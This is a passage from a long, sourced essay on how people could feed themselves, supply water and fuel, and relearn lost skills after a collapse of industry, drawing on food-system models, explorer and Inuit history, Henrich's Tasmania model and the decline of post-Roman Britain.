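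The equation also doesn't account for farmers changing what they grow, for example by rotating grain with legumes, and this omission biases its estimate in the opposite direction.

### The argument that everyone could still be fed

Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, in *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, assumed a bigger fall in yields and still concluded that there could be enough food for everybody. They estimated from harvests before industrial farming that yields without industry would be about 60 per cent lower than today's. Japanese rice yields in 1870 were about 40 per cent below the world average in 2000, and American wheat yields in 1860 were about 70 per cent below it. The researchers thought their estimate was cautious because farmers now know much more about soil and pests.

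Under Cole and colleagues' plan, people would stop using edible crops for animal feed and fuel. They would slaughter most livestock and dry the meat over wood fires. Farmers would plant many more legumes for nitrogen and return human waste to the fields, adding ash from scrap wood in landfills for potassium. People would also halve food losses after harvest, now about 35 per cent, by harvesting more carefully and wasting less at home. The team calculated that these steps would provide 115 per cent of the food humanity needs.

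Cattle have been proposed as a replacement for tractors. The world has about 1.4 billion cattle, or one for every 1.2 hectares of cultivated land, and a working animal before industrialisation typically served 7.4 hectares. But most of today's cattle have never pulled anything, and most farms have no yokes or animal-drawn ploughs. Cuban farmers went back to oxen in the 1990s, but they started with trained animals and people who knew how to handle them.

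If this were not enough, people could clear forests. Sawing down that many trees by hand would take too long, so Cole and colleagues suggested killing each tree by cutting a ring of bark from its trunk, then burning the wood once it had dried. Farming all the world's forested land could raise output to 380 per cent of need, though they considered this a last resort. Denkenberger, Cole and colleagues (2017), in *Feeding everyone if the sun is obscured and industry is disabled*, added foods such as mushrooms grown on dead trees and edible extracts from leaves, for a worse case in which smoke or ash also dims the sun.

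The plan depends heavily on the first year. Cole and colleagues accepted that most of the new farmers would never have farmed by hand, that tools would take time to make, and that some irrigated land would become useless. They expected people to live on stored food in the meantime, but estimated that the world's stores would last about four months, even if people ate almost no meat and wasted little. Moersdorf and colleagues cite a range of four to seven months. Winter wheat takes about nine months from sowing to harvest, so the first harvest would have to come mostly from crops already in the ground.

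Cole and colleagues also wrote that they would "leave economics and politics for future work". Their study is therefore evidence about how much food people could physically produce, but gives little idea of how many would get any.

### Calories per person

Cole and colleagues put the world's food production at about 3.8 billion tonnes a year, measured as dry carbohydrate. A kilogram of carbohydrate contains about 4,000 kilocalories, and in 2016, when they did this work, there were about 7.4 billion people. Farms therefore grew

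3.8 trillion kg × 4,000 kcal ÷ (7.4 billion people × 365 days) ≈ 5,600 kcal per person per day.

The average person needs about 2,100 calories a day. The world grows far more crop calories than that per person, partly because people eat little more than half of them directly. According to *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025), 36 per cent go to animals and another 9 per cent to fuel and other uses.

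The table applies three possible losses to the 5,600 kilocalories. The last two columns assume that people halve post-harvest losses to 17.5 per cent.

| Yield loss | Grown per person per day | Left if people eat all the crops | Left if 45% still goes to animals, fuel and other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,600 kcal | 4,600 kcal | 2,600 kcal |
| 37% (wheat, first year) | 3,500 kcal | 2,900 kcal | 1,600 kcal |
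| 48% (wheat and maize, later years) | 2,900 kcal | 2,400 kcal | 1,300 kcal |
| 60% (Cole and colleagues) | 2,300 kcal | 1,900 kcal | 1,000 kcal |

How people use animal feed and fuel crops matters more than the difference between the models. With a 48 per cent loss, people would have slightly more than they need if they ate all the crops, but far too little if they used them as they do now. Meat, milk and eggs would make up only a little of the difference, since chickens need about eight calories of feed for each calorie of food and cattle need more than 30. If people also kept losing 35 per cent of food after harvest, the 2,400 kilocalories would fall to 1,900.

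The 60 per cent row gives 88 per cent of need, well below the 115 per cent that Cole and colleagues reported. They did not show every step, and they may have counted other food. In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) put yields without industry at about 1.3 dry tonnes per hectare. On the world's 1.7 billion cultivated hectares, that would leave about 2,700 kilocalories per person per day after waste. Estimates from overlapping teams therefore fall both above and below 2,100 kilocalories, and people who plough and harvest by hand would need more than 2,100.

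Feeding people would be much easier in some countries. García Martínez and colleagues calculated that the maize Americans made into fuel in 2022 contained enough calories for 600 million people, nearly twice the population of the United States. Argentina grows enough crop calories for about 13 times its population.

### Which regions would run short

The two yield studies disagree most about Europe. Cole and colleagues compared each continent's yields with those of pre-industrial farmers, and the losses in the table follow from their ratios. The figures from Moersdorf and colleagues are for later years, except for Africa and Asia, where they average both stages.

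| Region | Yield loss, Cole and colleagues | Yield loss, Moersdorf and colleagues | Stored food | Food per person per day without industry (Cole and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 86% | 44% | 6.9 months | 1,300 kcal |
| North America | 58% | 48% | 9.7 months | 5,500 kcal |
| Oceania | 58% | 48% | 13.2 months | 7,400 kcal |
| South America | 50% | 44% | 5.0 months | 3,300 kcal |
| Asia | 50% | 32% | 3.4 months | 2,200 kcal |
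| Africa | 23% | 26% | 1.7 months | 1,800 kcal |

Cole and colleagues based the European figure on wheat, which yields about seven times as much there as it did before industry. If Europe lost only 44 per cent, it would grow about four times as much food as they expected and could probably feed itself. They thought 280 million people would have to leave Europe and 160 million would have to leave Africa, nearly all for North America.

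Africa's farming depends little on industry, so its harvests would fall least. The continent would still be at risk, because it has little stored food and many of its countries rely on imported grain.

### Whether the food would reach people

A country can have enough food and still be unable to deliver it. *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) models food supply by linking the electric grid, liquid fossil fuels, the internet, transport and the workforce. Its system-dynamics model tracks quantities such as stored fuel over time and calculates how a shortage of one thing affects the others, so the researchers can follow a failure as it spreads from one system to the next.

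Blouin and colleagues tested the model on Venezuela's 2019 blackouts and concluded that it could predict how an outage affects food. This is useful evidence, but the main blackout was short, and its effects are hard to separate from those of the earlier hunger crisis. The economist Francisco Rodríguez (2022) argued in *The economic determinants of Venezuela's hunger crisis* that the crisis began when oil revenue fell by more than 90% and the country could no longer afford to import food and farm supplies.

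The researchers then modelled two attacks on the United States. In the first, a cyberattack severely damages the grid, and engineers restore it within a few weeks or months. People would eat much less, but there would probably be enough calories for everyone if they shared the food fairly. In the second, an electromagnetic pulse hits most of the mainland and recovery takes a year, which could cause a famine.

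These results fall between the first two positions in the debate. A national blackout of several weeks need not kill most people, or even many, but sharing food fairly across the country without working shops or card payments would be very difficult. The year-long case supports the EMP Commission's fear of famine, but not any particular death toll.

Countries that import much of their food would also face a drop in imports. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, combined the later-year losses from Moersdorf and colleagues with records of trade in the same four crops in 2022. They found that most countries would lose between 25 and 50 per cent of their imports. Many of the biggest exporters have highly industrial farms, so their harvests would fall sharply.

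This is probably an underestimate, because the researchers cut each country's exports in proportion to its yields. Suppose a country grows 100 tonnes of grain, uses 70 and exports 30, then loses 40 per cent of its harvest. In the model it would export 18 tonnes and keep 42. A real government would more likely keep all 60. The model also leaves out ports without power, ships without fuel and banks that cannot process payments. But an exporter that stopped feeding grain to animals could have more to sell than the model assumes.

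Communication would also be a problem. Denkenberger and colleagues proposed a worldwide network of shortwave radios to tell people that a plan existed and to coordinate aid. Shortwave signals can travel thousands of kilometres without cables or satellites. In 2021 the researchers thought only thousands of people had heard of their proposals, many of which were untested.

### Moving people to the food

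If people can't move the food, they may have to go to it. Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016), in *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled*, proposed fitting existing ships with sails. Cole and colleagues used this idea to plan moving 440 million people between continents, with the ships carrying grain on the way back. They called the plan physically feasible by a factor of ten, but did not consider whether the receiving countries would agree. At 5,000 passengers per voyage, it would need 88,000 voyages.

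Fitting sails to large ships is more promising than building small sailing ships, because large ships carry far more food. Low-tech Magazine (2021) compared a design for a new sailing cargo ship, the EcoClipper500, with modern freighters. The sailing ship would carry about 500 tonnes, whereas a modern cargo ship carries around 50,000 on average with a crew of 20 to 25. A million people eating only grain would need about 620 tonnes a day, so the EcoClipper500's cargo would feed them for less than a day and the modern ship's for about 80 days.

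Sailing would also be slow. Cole and colleagues used 12,000 kilometres as a typical ocean distance, which would take 50 days to sail at ten kilometres an hour. Africa's stored food would run out about when the first ships arrived, even if they left on the first day, and nobody could equip them that quickly.

On land, animals could pull carts or lorries, but this would be far slower and more costly than going by sea. For most people, a much shorter move from a city to nearby farmland would be more realistic. They could also help with the harvest, though farming communities would have to house and feed them before they were of much use.

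### Water and sewage

Most city water supplies would fail within days, long before people ran out of food. Abdelkhaliq and colleagues concluded that people could meet nearly everyone's needs for water, sanitation, heating and transport without industry, at least in the short and medium term.

Supplying water on a small scale takes fairly simple engineering. The *Sphere Handbook*, which aid agencies use as a minimum standard in disasters, recommends 15 litres of water per person per day and no more than 500 people for each hand pump. A city of a million people would need about 2,000 hand pumps. Simple suction pumps work only where the water is less than about eight metres down, because they rely on air pressure to push the water up. Deeper wells need a pump that sits below the water level.

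A 25-kilowatt generator could pump enough water to give almost 150,000 people 15 litres each a day. With pumps that are 50 per cent efficient, it could lift about 2,200 cubic metres a day from a depth of 50 metres. But the water would have to come from about 15 wells like those that Germany keeps for emergencies, and somebody would have to carry or pipe it to homes.

People would then have to make the water safe. Boiling works, but it takes a lot of fuel. Heating three litres of drinking water from 20 to 100 degrees requires about one megajoule. Dry firewood contains about 16 megajoules per kilogram, and an open fire delivers perhaps a tenth of that to the pot, so each person would need about 0.6 kilograms of wood a day. For a million people that is 600 tonnes a day, about the same weight as their grain. Leaving water in clear plastic bottles in strong sunlight for six hours also kills most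 germs and uses no fuel, but it takes longer under cloud and doesn't work well with muddy water. Chlorine is easier to use, but the supply would run out once factories stopped making it.

Sewage is harder to deal with in a city than in a village. Flush toilets are useless without running water, and few blocks of flats have room for latrines. The *Sphere Handbook* recommends one toilet for every 20 people, so a city of a million would need 50,000, all at a safe distance from the wells.

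Human waste would also be valuable as fertiliser. A person excretes roughly four kilograms of nitrogen a year, so humanity produces about a quarter as much as the 119 million tonnes that farmers spread as fertiliser. Some of it would escape into the air or wash away, and much of it would be in cities, far from the fields. Farmers would have to compost the waste properly first, because fresh human waste on vegetables spreads cholera, dysentery and worms. Collecting it for farms would conflict with the safest plan for sanitation, which is to keep waste away from food and water.

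### Wood for heating and engines

Wood would be the most obvious fuel for heating and cooking, and it could also replace some petrol and diesel. When wood gets very hot with too little air to burn completely, it gives off carbon monoxide and hydrogen, and an engine can run on this mixture. Drivers used it widely in the Second World War, when petrol was scarce. LaFontaine and Zimmerman later wrote a manual for FEMA, the US disaster agency, to preserve this knowledge. It explains how a competent mechanic could build a generator for this gas to power a tractor or lorry. The gas is poisonous, so carbon monoxide deaths would probably rise if many beginners made it.

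Nelson, Turchin and Denkenberger (2024) estimated in *Wood Gasification* that the world's fuel stocks would last an average of 195 days after a collapse. Wood gas, more efficient use of vehicles and lower food consumption could together extend this to 757 days. Diesel ran out first in every case they considered. The 195-day estimate is about half as long as the year for which Moersdorf and colleagues assumed farmers would have diesel, probably because lorries and other users would need it too. If tractors stopped after six months, some of the first-year harvest losses would be closer to those of later years.

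The machinery works, at least in trials. Groenier, Kees and colleagues (2010) reported in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Using Wood To Produce Electricity* that a demonstration unit at a US Forest Service centre could produce nearly 25 kilowatts, though it needed an operator. A generator like this could run the water pumps described above. Engines need wood in small, even pieces, and Vennard, Pearce and Denkenberger (2024) designed and tested a chipper for this in *Wood Chipper Design for Biofuel Production*. But unless thousands of chippers and gas units were stockpiled beforehand, people would have to make them after the factories had closed.

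Each of these proposals also needs wood or the land that grows it. Families would want firewood for cooking, heating and boiling water, drivers would want wood chips for their engines, and blacksmiths would want charcoal. Farmers would burn scrap timber for its ash, and some would clear forests to plant crops. A thinly populated region with large forests might meet all these demands, but the land around a large city would soon be stripped of trees, as Sarajevo's parks were during the siege.

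## Could lost skills be relearned?

The plans for feeding people without industry assume that millions of beginners could learn to plough with cattle, save seed and make their own tools. Survivors would be as intelligent as the people who did these things in the past, and hunger would strongly motivate them, but anthropologists who study how skills pass between generations doubt that intelligence and motivation would be enough. Part of their evidence is that explorers have starved in places where local people lived well.

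### Stranded explorers

In 1860 Robert O'Hara Burke and William Wills left Melbourne to cross Australia from south to north. On the way back in 1861, they and John King ran short of food at Cooper Creek, in the dry interior. The local Yandruwandha people shared food with them, including cakes made from nardoo, a clover-like fern. When the Yandruwandha moved on, the three men gathered nardoo themselves and lived mainly on it.

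Nardoo contains an enzyme that breaks down vitamin B1, and a lack of this vitamin causes beriberi. Burke and Wills died of malnutrition hastened by beriberi, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills*. They had little warning because nardoo satisfied their hunger. Wills wrote in his diary that "starvation on nardoo is by no means unpleasant", apart from the weakness.

Accounts differ about Burke and Wills's mistake. According to State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides*, they failed to soak the nardoo. According to the Friends of the Australian National Botanic Gardens' *Burke and Wills and Nardoo*, the Yandruwandha's method of preparing it removed only part of the danger, and the Yandruwandha also got vitamins from a very varied diet. If so, the explorers could have followed the method exactly and still fallen ill.

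The explorers had often responded to the Yandruwandha's offers of help with suspicion, and sometimes with hostility. After Burke and Wills died, King went to find the Yandruwandha, who fed him until a rescue party arrived in September 1861.

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, treat such cases as natural experiments. Their main example is Sir John Franklin's British expedition, which sailed for the Canadian Arctic in 1845 with two ships, a handpicked crew, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and all the men died of starvation and scurvy. Lead from their tinned food may have made things worse. The Netsilik Inuit had lived on the same island for almost a thousand years.

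The Netsilik way of catching a seal in winter shows how much the sailors would have needed to know. A hunter found a breathing hole under the snow, opened it and smelled it to check that a seal still used it. He felt the shape of the hole with a curved piece of antler to plan his thrust, then covered most of it again and tied a bit of down over the gap. He waited without moving, sometimes for hours, until the down stirred, then struck with a harpoon whose head came off in the seal and was tied to a line. He needed caribou-skin clothing to survive the wait.

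The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on King William Island from 1903. He asked the Netsilik to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dog sleds, and his whole crew survived both winters.

The comparison is not quite fair to Franklin's men. The expedition started with 129 men, while the Netsilik lived in small groups, so the area might not have fed the whole crew even if they had hunted well. Writers also tend to remember the expeditions that ended badly. But Amundsen's success is good evidence that outsiders can learn difficult skills within a year or two if someone teaches them.

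### What the Polar Inuit lost

An epidemic can leave a people in a similar position in their own country. In the 1820s, one apparently killed many of the older and more knowledgeable Polar Inuit, a small, isolated group in north-west Greenland. The survivors followed custom and buried the dead with their possessions, so they lost the tools as well as the people who could make them.

Explorers who wintered near the Polar Inuit in 1853 and 1861 found them without kayaks, bows and arrows, or leisters, the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing. Their snow houses lacked the long entrance tunnels that keep in heat. They could not hunt caribou, and they caught few fish although the streams were full of them.

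Around 1862, a group of Inuit from Baffin Island, in Canada, came to the Polar Inuit and showed them how to make the tools they had lost. The Polar Inuit adopted the tools at once, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow. Their new kayaks were broad, like those of Baffin Island, which supports the account that they learned the skill from the visitors.

For about 40 years, the Polar Inuit remembered that kayaks and bows existed but could not work out how to make them. Boyd and colleagues conclude that people depend on cumulative culture, the skills and tools built up over generations that no one person could invent alone. *The cultural evolution of technology* likewise attributes the invention of complex tools to populations rather than individuals.

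### Henrich's model of Tasmania

Small populations may also lose skills slowly, without an epidemic. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Mainland Australians 200 kilometres away had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and sewn bark canoes.

Archaeologists have found signs that Tasmanians lost skills gradually. At Rocky Cape, in the north-west, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared. Fish bones also disappeared from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, though some researchers think the earlier fish bones came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered.

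Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, explained this with a model of copying. Suppose that N people each try to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse than that person, typically by an amount α (alpha), which is larger for skills that are harder to learn. Their results also vary, and β (beta) measures the spread. A few learners do better than the expert through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. The average change in skill per generation is

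−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N, and 0.577 is a constant that comes from the lopsided curve Henrich assumed for the results. A larger N makes an unusually good result more likely, so the second term grows with the number of learners. Skill improves if that term is larger than α and declines if it is smaller.

If α is seven times β, average skill rises by 1.87β each generation with 4,000 learners and falls by 0.43β with 400. It stays constant at about 616 learners. The table lists this threshold for easier and harder skills.

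| α divided by β | Learners needed to keep the skill |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 83 |
| 7 | about 616 |
| 9 | about 4,550 |
| 12 | about 91,000 |

Each increase of one in the ratio multiplies the number of learners needed by about 2.7. The textbook chapter *Demography* reports similar thresholds from computer simulations, about 639 learners for a ratio of 7 and 4,806 for a ratio of 9.

N is the number of people learning a particular skill, not the whole population. About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived. After leaving out children, old people and the sex that did not practise the skill, Henrich estimated 800 to 1,000 learners. By his formula, that many learners can keep any skill with a ratio up to about 7.3 to 7.5. Tasmanians would gradually have lost harder skills and kept or improved easier ones, which fits the slight improvement in their stone tools. However, nobody has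 measured the ratio for Tasmanian bone tools, so we can't check whether it was above that limit.

### Objections to the model

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both Henrich's model and its account of Tasmania. They argue that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents and rarely from the most skilled person in the whole population. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, had found that Henrich's result holds if skill follows a bell curve, but not if learners copy people at random.

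They also object that people can make up for lost talent by practising more, and that a less skilled population need not give up a tool. If an epidemic kills the best net-makers and the daily catch falls from 100 fish to 90, people may go on using worse nets, especially since there are fewer people to feed.

They argue that bone points are the only kind of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. After giving them up, Tasmanians still made woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which were harder to make.

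Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the original model already allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the best person only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the formula is multiplied by p. Skills then change more slowly, but the threshold stays the same unless p is zero. They cite field studies in which children learn first from their parents and later from somebody better, such as Aka boys in central Africa who learn to hunt elephants from great hunters. They also point out that losing one part of the knowledge can make a tool useless, like a bow without a string.

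That reply seems right about parents, but it deferred the discussion of Tasmania to another paper, so it does not answer the objection about bone points. The model is better evidence that a small population can lose skills than that Tasmanians lost them.

Comparisons of real societies give mixed results on whether larger populations have more complex tools. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight adequate tests, two of which supported this link. Henrich and colleagues replied that the others used overlapping data and relied on census counts instead of the number of people who shared knowledge. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* found simpler fishing tools on islands with small populations. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that, among 40 farming and herding groups, larger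 populations had more varied and complex tools. *Expanding the causal menu* reports that studies of hunter-gatherers have mostly found that the risk of running out of food predicts their tools better than population size does. Most survivors of a technological collapse would have to farm, so the result for farmers is more relevant.

### Experiments on group size

Psychologists have tried to reproduce the effect in the laboratory, usually with chains of students in which each "generation" sees what the previous one made and then tries the task. In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi (2014) showed 80 students either one or three unfinished 100-piece jigsaws from the previous generation, then gave each student 12 minutes to complete as much of the puzzle as they could. They also describe three earlier experiments, by Caldwell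 and Millen, Derex and colleagues, and Muthukrishna and colleagues. In the largest of these chain experiments, reported in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* by Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), 543 students folded paper planes.

| Task and year | Groups compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paper planes, 2010 | One, two or three people to copy | No difference |
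| Drawing arrowheads and fishing nets on a computer, 2013 | Groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 | Only groups of 8 and 16 improved the arrowheads and kept up the harder nets |
| Image editing and knots, 2014 | One or five people per generation | Groups of five improved their images and kept more of the knots |
| Jigsaws, 2014 | One or three people per generation | Only groups of three improved |
| Paper planes, 2019 | One, two or four people to copy | Only those with one person to copy improved |

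In the 2013 experiment, 366 male students watched a short video and then played 15 rounds, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the data in *Group size and cultural complexity* and concluded that the larger groups had done worse.

In the 2019 experiment, planes flew 1.21 metres further after eight generations when each student had one person to copy. With two or four people to copy, the distance did not change significantly. Fay and colleagues found that students with more planes to look at copied them less accurately, probably because they had too much to remember. Derex and Mesoudi object in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures* that the students had to study every plane, while learners in Henrich's model choose whom to copy. The objection is fair, because people usually can choose in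 real life.

Students who each built eight paper planes alone improved by 1.38 metres, about as much as the chain with one person to copy. Trial and error therefore works well when each attempt takes a few minutes and uses one sheet of paper. A wheat farmer gets one attempt a year and may die if it fails.

These experiments lasted minutes, and the participants were well-fed students with nothing at stake. They support the idea that access to more people can help learners, but they cannot show how quickly a hungry town would learn to farm.

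### Books, surviving experts and small towns

A modern population is far larger than Tasmania's, and it can read. Literacy should help with gradual loss, because a reader can return to the original instructions instead of copying a neighbour's mistakes. In the model, books and teaching make α smaller. In the 2014 image-editing experiment, students passed on written instructions, which became more effective over the generations in groups of five. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports that skills accumulate more easily when people can teach or use language, and when groups have some contact.

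Survivors would also have many finished objects to copy. Weavers in Tonga lost a method that had impressed Captain Cook's expedition in the eighteenth century. According to Henrich and colleagues, people were able to begin reconstructing it from an old, tattered example from a museum.

The gradual losses that Henrich studied took thousands of years, so they would matter little to people trying to survive the first few winters. The Polar Inuit are a closer comparison, because they lost their experts within a few years. Old people are the most likely to remember farming with horses or hand tools, but they were also the most likely to die in the outages that epidemiologists have studied.

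Surviving experts would also be few, at least in rich countries. About 400,000 Amish people live in North America. Many of them still farm with horses, but around half are children, and many adults now work in other trades. If 50,000 of them each taught ten beginners per growing season, and every beginner did the same from the next year, the United States would have about 550,000 farmers who could work with horses after one season, six million after two and 67 million after three. Progress would be slower than this because most of the teachers in the third season would have only one harvest behind them. The skills could still spread quickly if people had a few years of stored food and could travel to the teachers.

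Local trades could be more fragile than farming. If a town cut off from its neighbours had 20 people learning to be blacksmiths, Henrich's formula implies that they could maintain only skills for which the average loss in copying, divided by the variation among learners, is below about 3.6. Books and contact with other towns would raise that limit. Worldwide, the one to two billion subsistence farmers would still know how to grow food by hand, though their knowledge of local soils, crops and seasons might not suit Ohio or Poland.

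### How long skills take to learn

Researchers have measured learning times for only a few traditional skills. For *Understanding stone tool-making skill acquisition* (2019), Justin Pargeter, Nada Khreisheh and Dietrich Stout trained 26 beginners to make stone handaxes like those of half a million years ago. The beginners improved over several months, with up to 90 hours of teaching and practice, but most did not reach an expert's standard. Ninety hours is less than three weeks of full-time work, so people could quickly learn to make a usable tool, though not a good one.

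Hunting takes much longer to master. *The life history of human foraging* (Koster et al., 2020) analysed about 23,000 records of hunts by more than 1,800 people at 40 places. Hunters were most productive on average between the ages of 30 and 35. Part of the improvement up to that age comes from growing up, so an adult beginner would not necessarily need 20 years, but someone who had only read a manual would be unlikely to feed a family by hunting. A crowded region would also soon run out of game.

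Crafts probably take less time to learn than the length of old apprenticeships suggests. From 1563, English law required seven-year apprenticeships for many trades. The historian Patrick Wallis (2008) found in *Apprenticeship and Training in Premodern England* that many apprentices left long before the end of their terms, and argued that they became useful to their masters fairly early. The seven-year term also let a master recover the cost of training an apprentice.

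Supervised farm work takes the least time to learn. The Women's Land Army, which recruited women to replace farm workers in wartime Britain, gave most of them about four weeks of training and some none. By 1943 about 80,000 women were milking cows, hoeing, harvesting and driving tractors. They could start so quickly because experienced farmers decided what to sow and when, and noticed when something went wrong.

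### What wartime Britain grew

The British government's Dig for Victory campaign also taught millions of people to grow vegetables at home, using leaflets, radio programmes and demonstration plots. The number of allotments, small plots that people rent to grow food, rose from about 800,000 in 1939 to about 1.4 million in 1943.

By official estimates, gardens and allotments produced more than a million tonnes of vegetables a year. A million tonnes shared among 48 million people is 57 grams each per day. Even if all of it had been potatoes, that would have provided about 45 kilocalories, roughly 2 per cent of what a person needs. Some estimates of the harvest are two or three times higher, but they still imply less than 150 kilocalories per person per day.

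Gardeners could have produced more calories by growing only potatoes. A standard allotment covers about 250 square metres. British farmers harvested around 17 tonnes of potatoes per hectare at the time, so a plot at that yield would produce about 425 kilograms, enough calories for one person for five months. A beginner without fertiliser would probably get less. The campaign was mainly meant to supply vitamins, so that ships and farms could concentrate on grain, and it did this well.

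Farms added far more calories. Keith Murray's official history, *Agriculture* (1955), estimated that their net output of calories rose by about 90 per cent between the last years of peace and 1943–44. Farmers achieved this largely by ploughing up pasture to plant wheat and potatoes, which feed many more people per hectare than cattle do. People without industry could still do the same. But British farmers also got more than 100,000 extra tractors and roughly three times as much nitrogen fertiliser, and the country never stopped importing food.

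Relearning might also take longer than stored food would last. Britain started with working shops, seed merchants, printers and a national radio service, yet it took about four years to reach 1.4 million allotments. Cuba's city gardens took several years to spread in the 1990s. Survivors of a global collapse would have stored food for only about four to seven months.

### Which skills could people recover?

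How long it takes to relearn a skill depends partly on how difficult it is, how often a beginner can try again, and what materials the work requires.

| Skill | What a beginner needs | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Boiling water, digging latrines, weeding, harvesting by hand | Clear instructions or a supervisor | Days to weeks |
| Growing potatoes, beans and other vegetables | Seed, land and advice on local conditions | One season for each attempt |
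| Ploughing with animals, saving seed, storing grain safely | A teacher, trained animals and several harvests | Several years |
| Smithing, making wheels, building a water mill | A master, tools and regular practice | Months for simple work, years for good work |
| Making ammonia, antibiotics or microchips | Specialists, factories and many suppliers | Longer than any one group could manage alone |

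These times are rough judgements, except where they draw on the evidence about supervised farm work. The main obstacle in the last row is rebuilding industry. A chemical engineer who survived would still know how to make ammonia, but would need high-pressure steel vessels, a catalyst and a steady supply of hydrogen.

Medicine also depends on supplies. From the late 1960s, China trained more than a million farmers as "barefoot doctors", usually for three to six months, to treat common illnesses and give vaccinations. Many communities could copy the training but could not make the vaccines.

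Small-scale production is sometimes possible, however. During the Second World War, Eva Saxl, a Czech refugee with diabetes, was living in Shanghai under Japanese occupation when the city ran out of insulin. She and her husband Victor, a textile engineer, found the original method for making it in a medical textbook. They extracted insulin from the pancreases of water buffalo and tested it on rabbits before she injected herself. By her later account, they supplied about 400 people until the war ended. Neither had made a drug before, but they had a laboratory, a helpful chemist and a slaughterhouse in a city of several million people.

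## What earlier collapses did to ordinary people

Societies have lost crafts that everyone took for granted, and some took centuries to get them back. Britain after Roman rule, Greece after its Bronze Age palaces and the Maya cities of Central America are among the best-studied cases. All three lost governments and long-distance trade, but most people kept farming with hand tools. Britain also lost most of its industry, so it comes closest to a technological collapse.

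### Britain after Roman rule

Roman rule in Britain ended around 410. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of collapses, Luke Kemp imagines a woman born there in 360. She could have grown up in a prosperous market town, paying with coins and hearing Latin. At sixty she would have been living in a country with no large towns, no currency and no Roman soldiers.

Archaeologists can trace the change best through pottery, because broken pots last in the ground. According to *The Fifth Century*, a study of stamped pottery, most workshops were winding down before 400, and there is very little evidence of kiln-firing after about 410. By around 420 potters had given up even the slow wheel, a simple turntable. People kept their old pots as long as they could, then robbed graves for more. At Cadbury in Somerset, people cooked in cremation urns from 200-year-old cemeteries, according to the *London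 Review of Books*.

Smiths also relied on scrap, making most fifth- and sixth-century metal objects from recycled Roman iron, according to Simon Esmonde Cleary's (2022) review of the historian Robin Fleming's *The Material Fall of Roman Britain*. Many of the fruits, vegetables and herbs that the Romans had introduced died out because nobody tended them, and some did not return for a thousand years. Fleming's list of skills that largely disappeared also includes plank-making, quarrying, commercial butchery and tanning (Boston College, *School Notes*, 2021).

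Potters in Ipswich began mass-producing jars and cooking pots in about 680, according to Suffolk County Council's *“Ipswich ware” pottery made for the first time in over 1,000 years*. The potter's wheel returned from the eighth century onwards, according to the Ashmolean Museum's *Fingerprints of the maker*. The other dates in the table are approximate.

| Technique | Disappeared | Came back | Gap |
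|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-produced pottery | About 410 | About 680 | 270 years |
| Potter's wheel | About 420 | Eighth century | 300 years or more |
| Coins in everyday use | Early fifth century | Late seventh century | About 250 years |
| New stone buildings | Early fifth century | About 600, for churches | Nearly 200 years |

Some of these skills came back from abroad. In the 670s the abbot Benedict Biscop fetched masons and glassmakers from Gaul, roughly modern France, to build his monastery in north-east England.

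Fleming argues that Roman Britain's industries declined because they had become too dependent on the state. By the late 300s a few large workshops supplied pottery to wide areas, using Roman roads, markets and military supply lines. When the state withdrew, they lost their customers and their transport at once. Esmonde Cleary finds this persuasive but complains that the book doesn't explain why nothing comparable happened across the Channel. The decline was also uneven. Antiquity's *Britain's economy did not collapse after the Romans left* (2025) reports that metal production at the Roman town of Aldborough, in Yorkshire, did not collapse immediately, based on a sediment core taken there.

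Nobody knows how many people died. Estimates put Roman Britain's population at about two to four million, and England had perhaps two million people in 1086, when William the Conqueror's officials surveyed it. Pollen from bogs and lakes suggests that farmers kept most of the land in use but grew less grain and grazed more animals, so sudden mass death is unlikely. Some Britons moved to Brittany, and many people migrated to Britain across the North Sea. In 2022 Joscha Gretzinger and colleagues reported in *Nature* that people buried in early medieval eastern and southern England owed about three-quarters of their ancestry to these migrants.

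The survivors no longer paid Roman taxes or supported landowners who had mosaic floors. But in *Recycling in Britain after the Fall of Rome's Metal Economy*, Fleming (2012) concluded that most people were "profoundly poor" for the first three or four generations after the collapse.

### Greece after the palaces

In the thirteenth century BC, palaces such as Mycenae and Pylos controlled much of the land and labour of southern Greece. Their clerks kept accounts on clay tablets in a script called Linear B. Fires destroyed most of the palaces around 1200 BC, and archaeologists have found no Greek writing from the mainland for roughly the next 400 years. Greeks then adopted a new alphabet from the Phoenicians.

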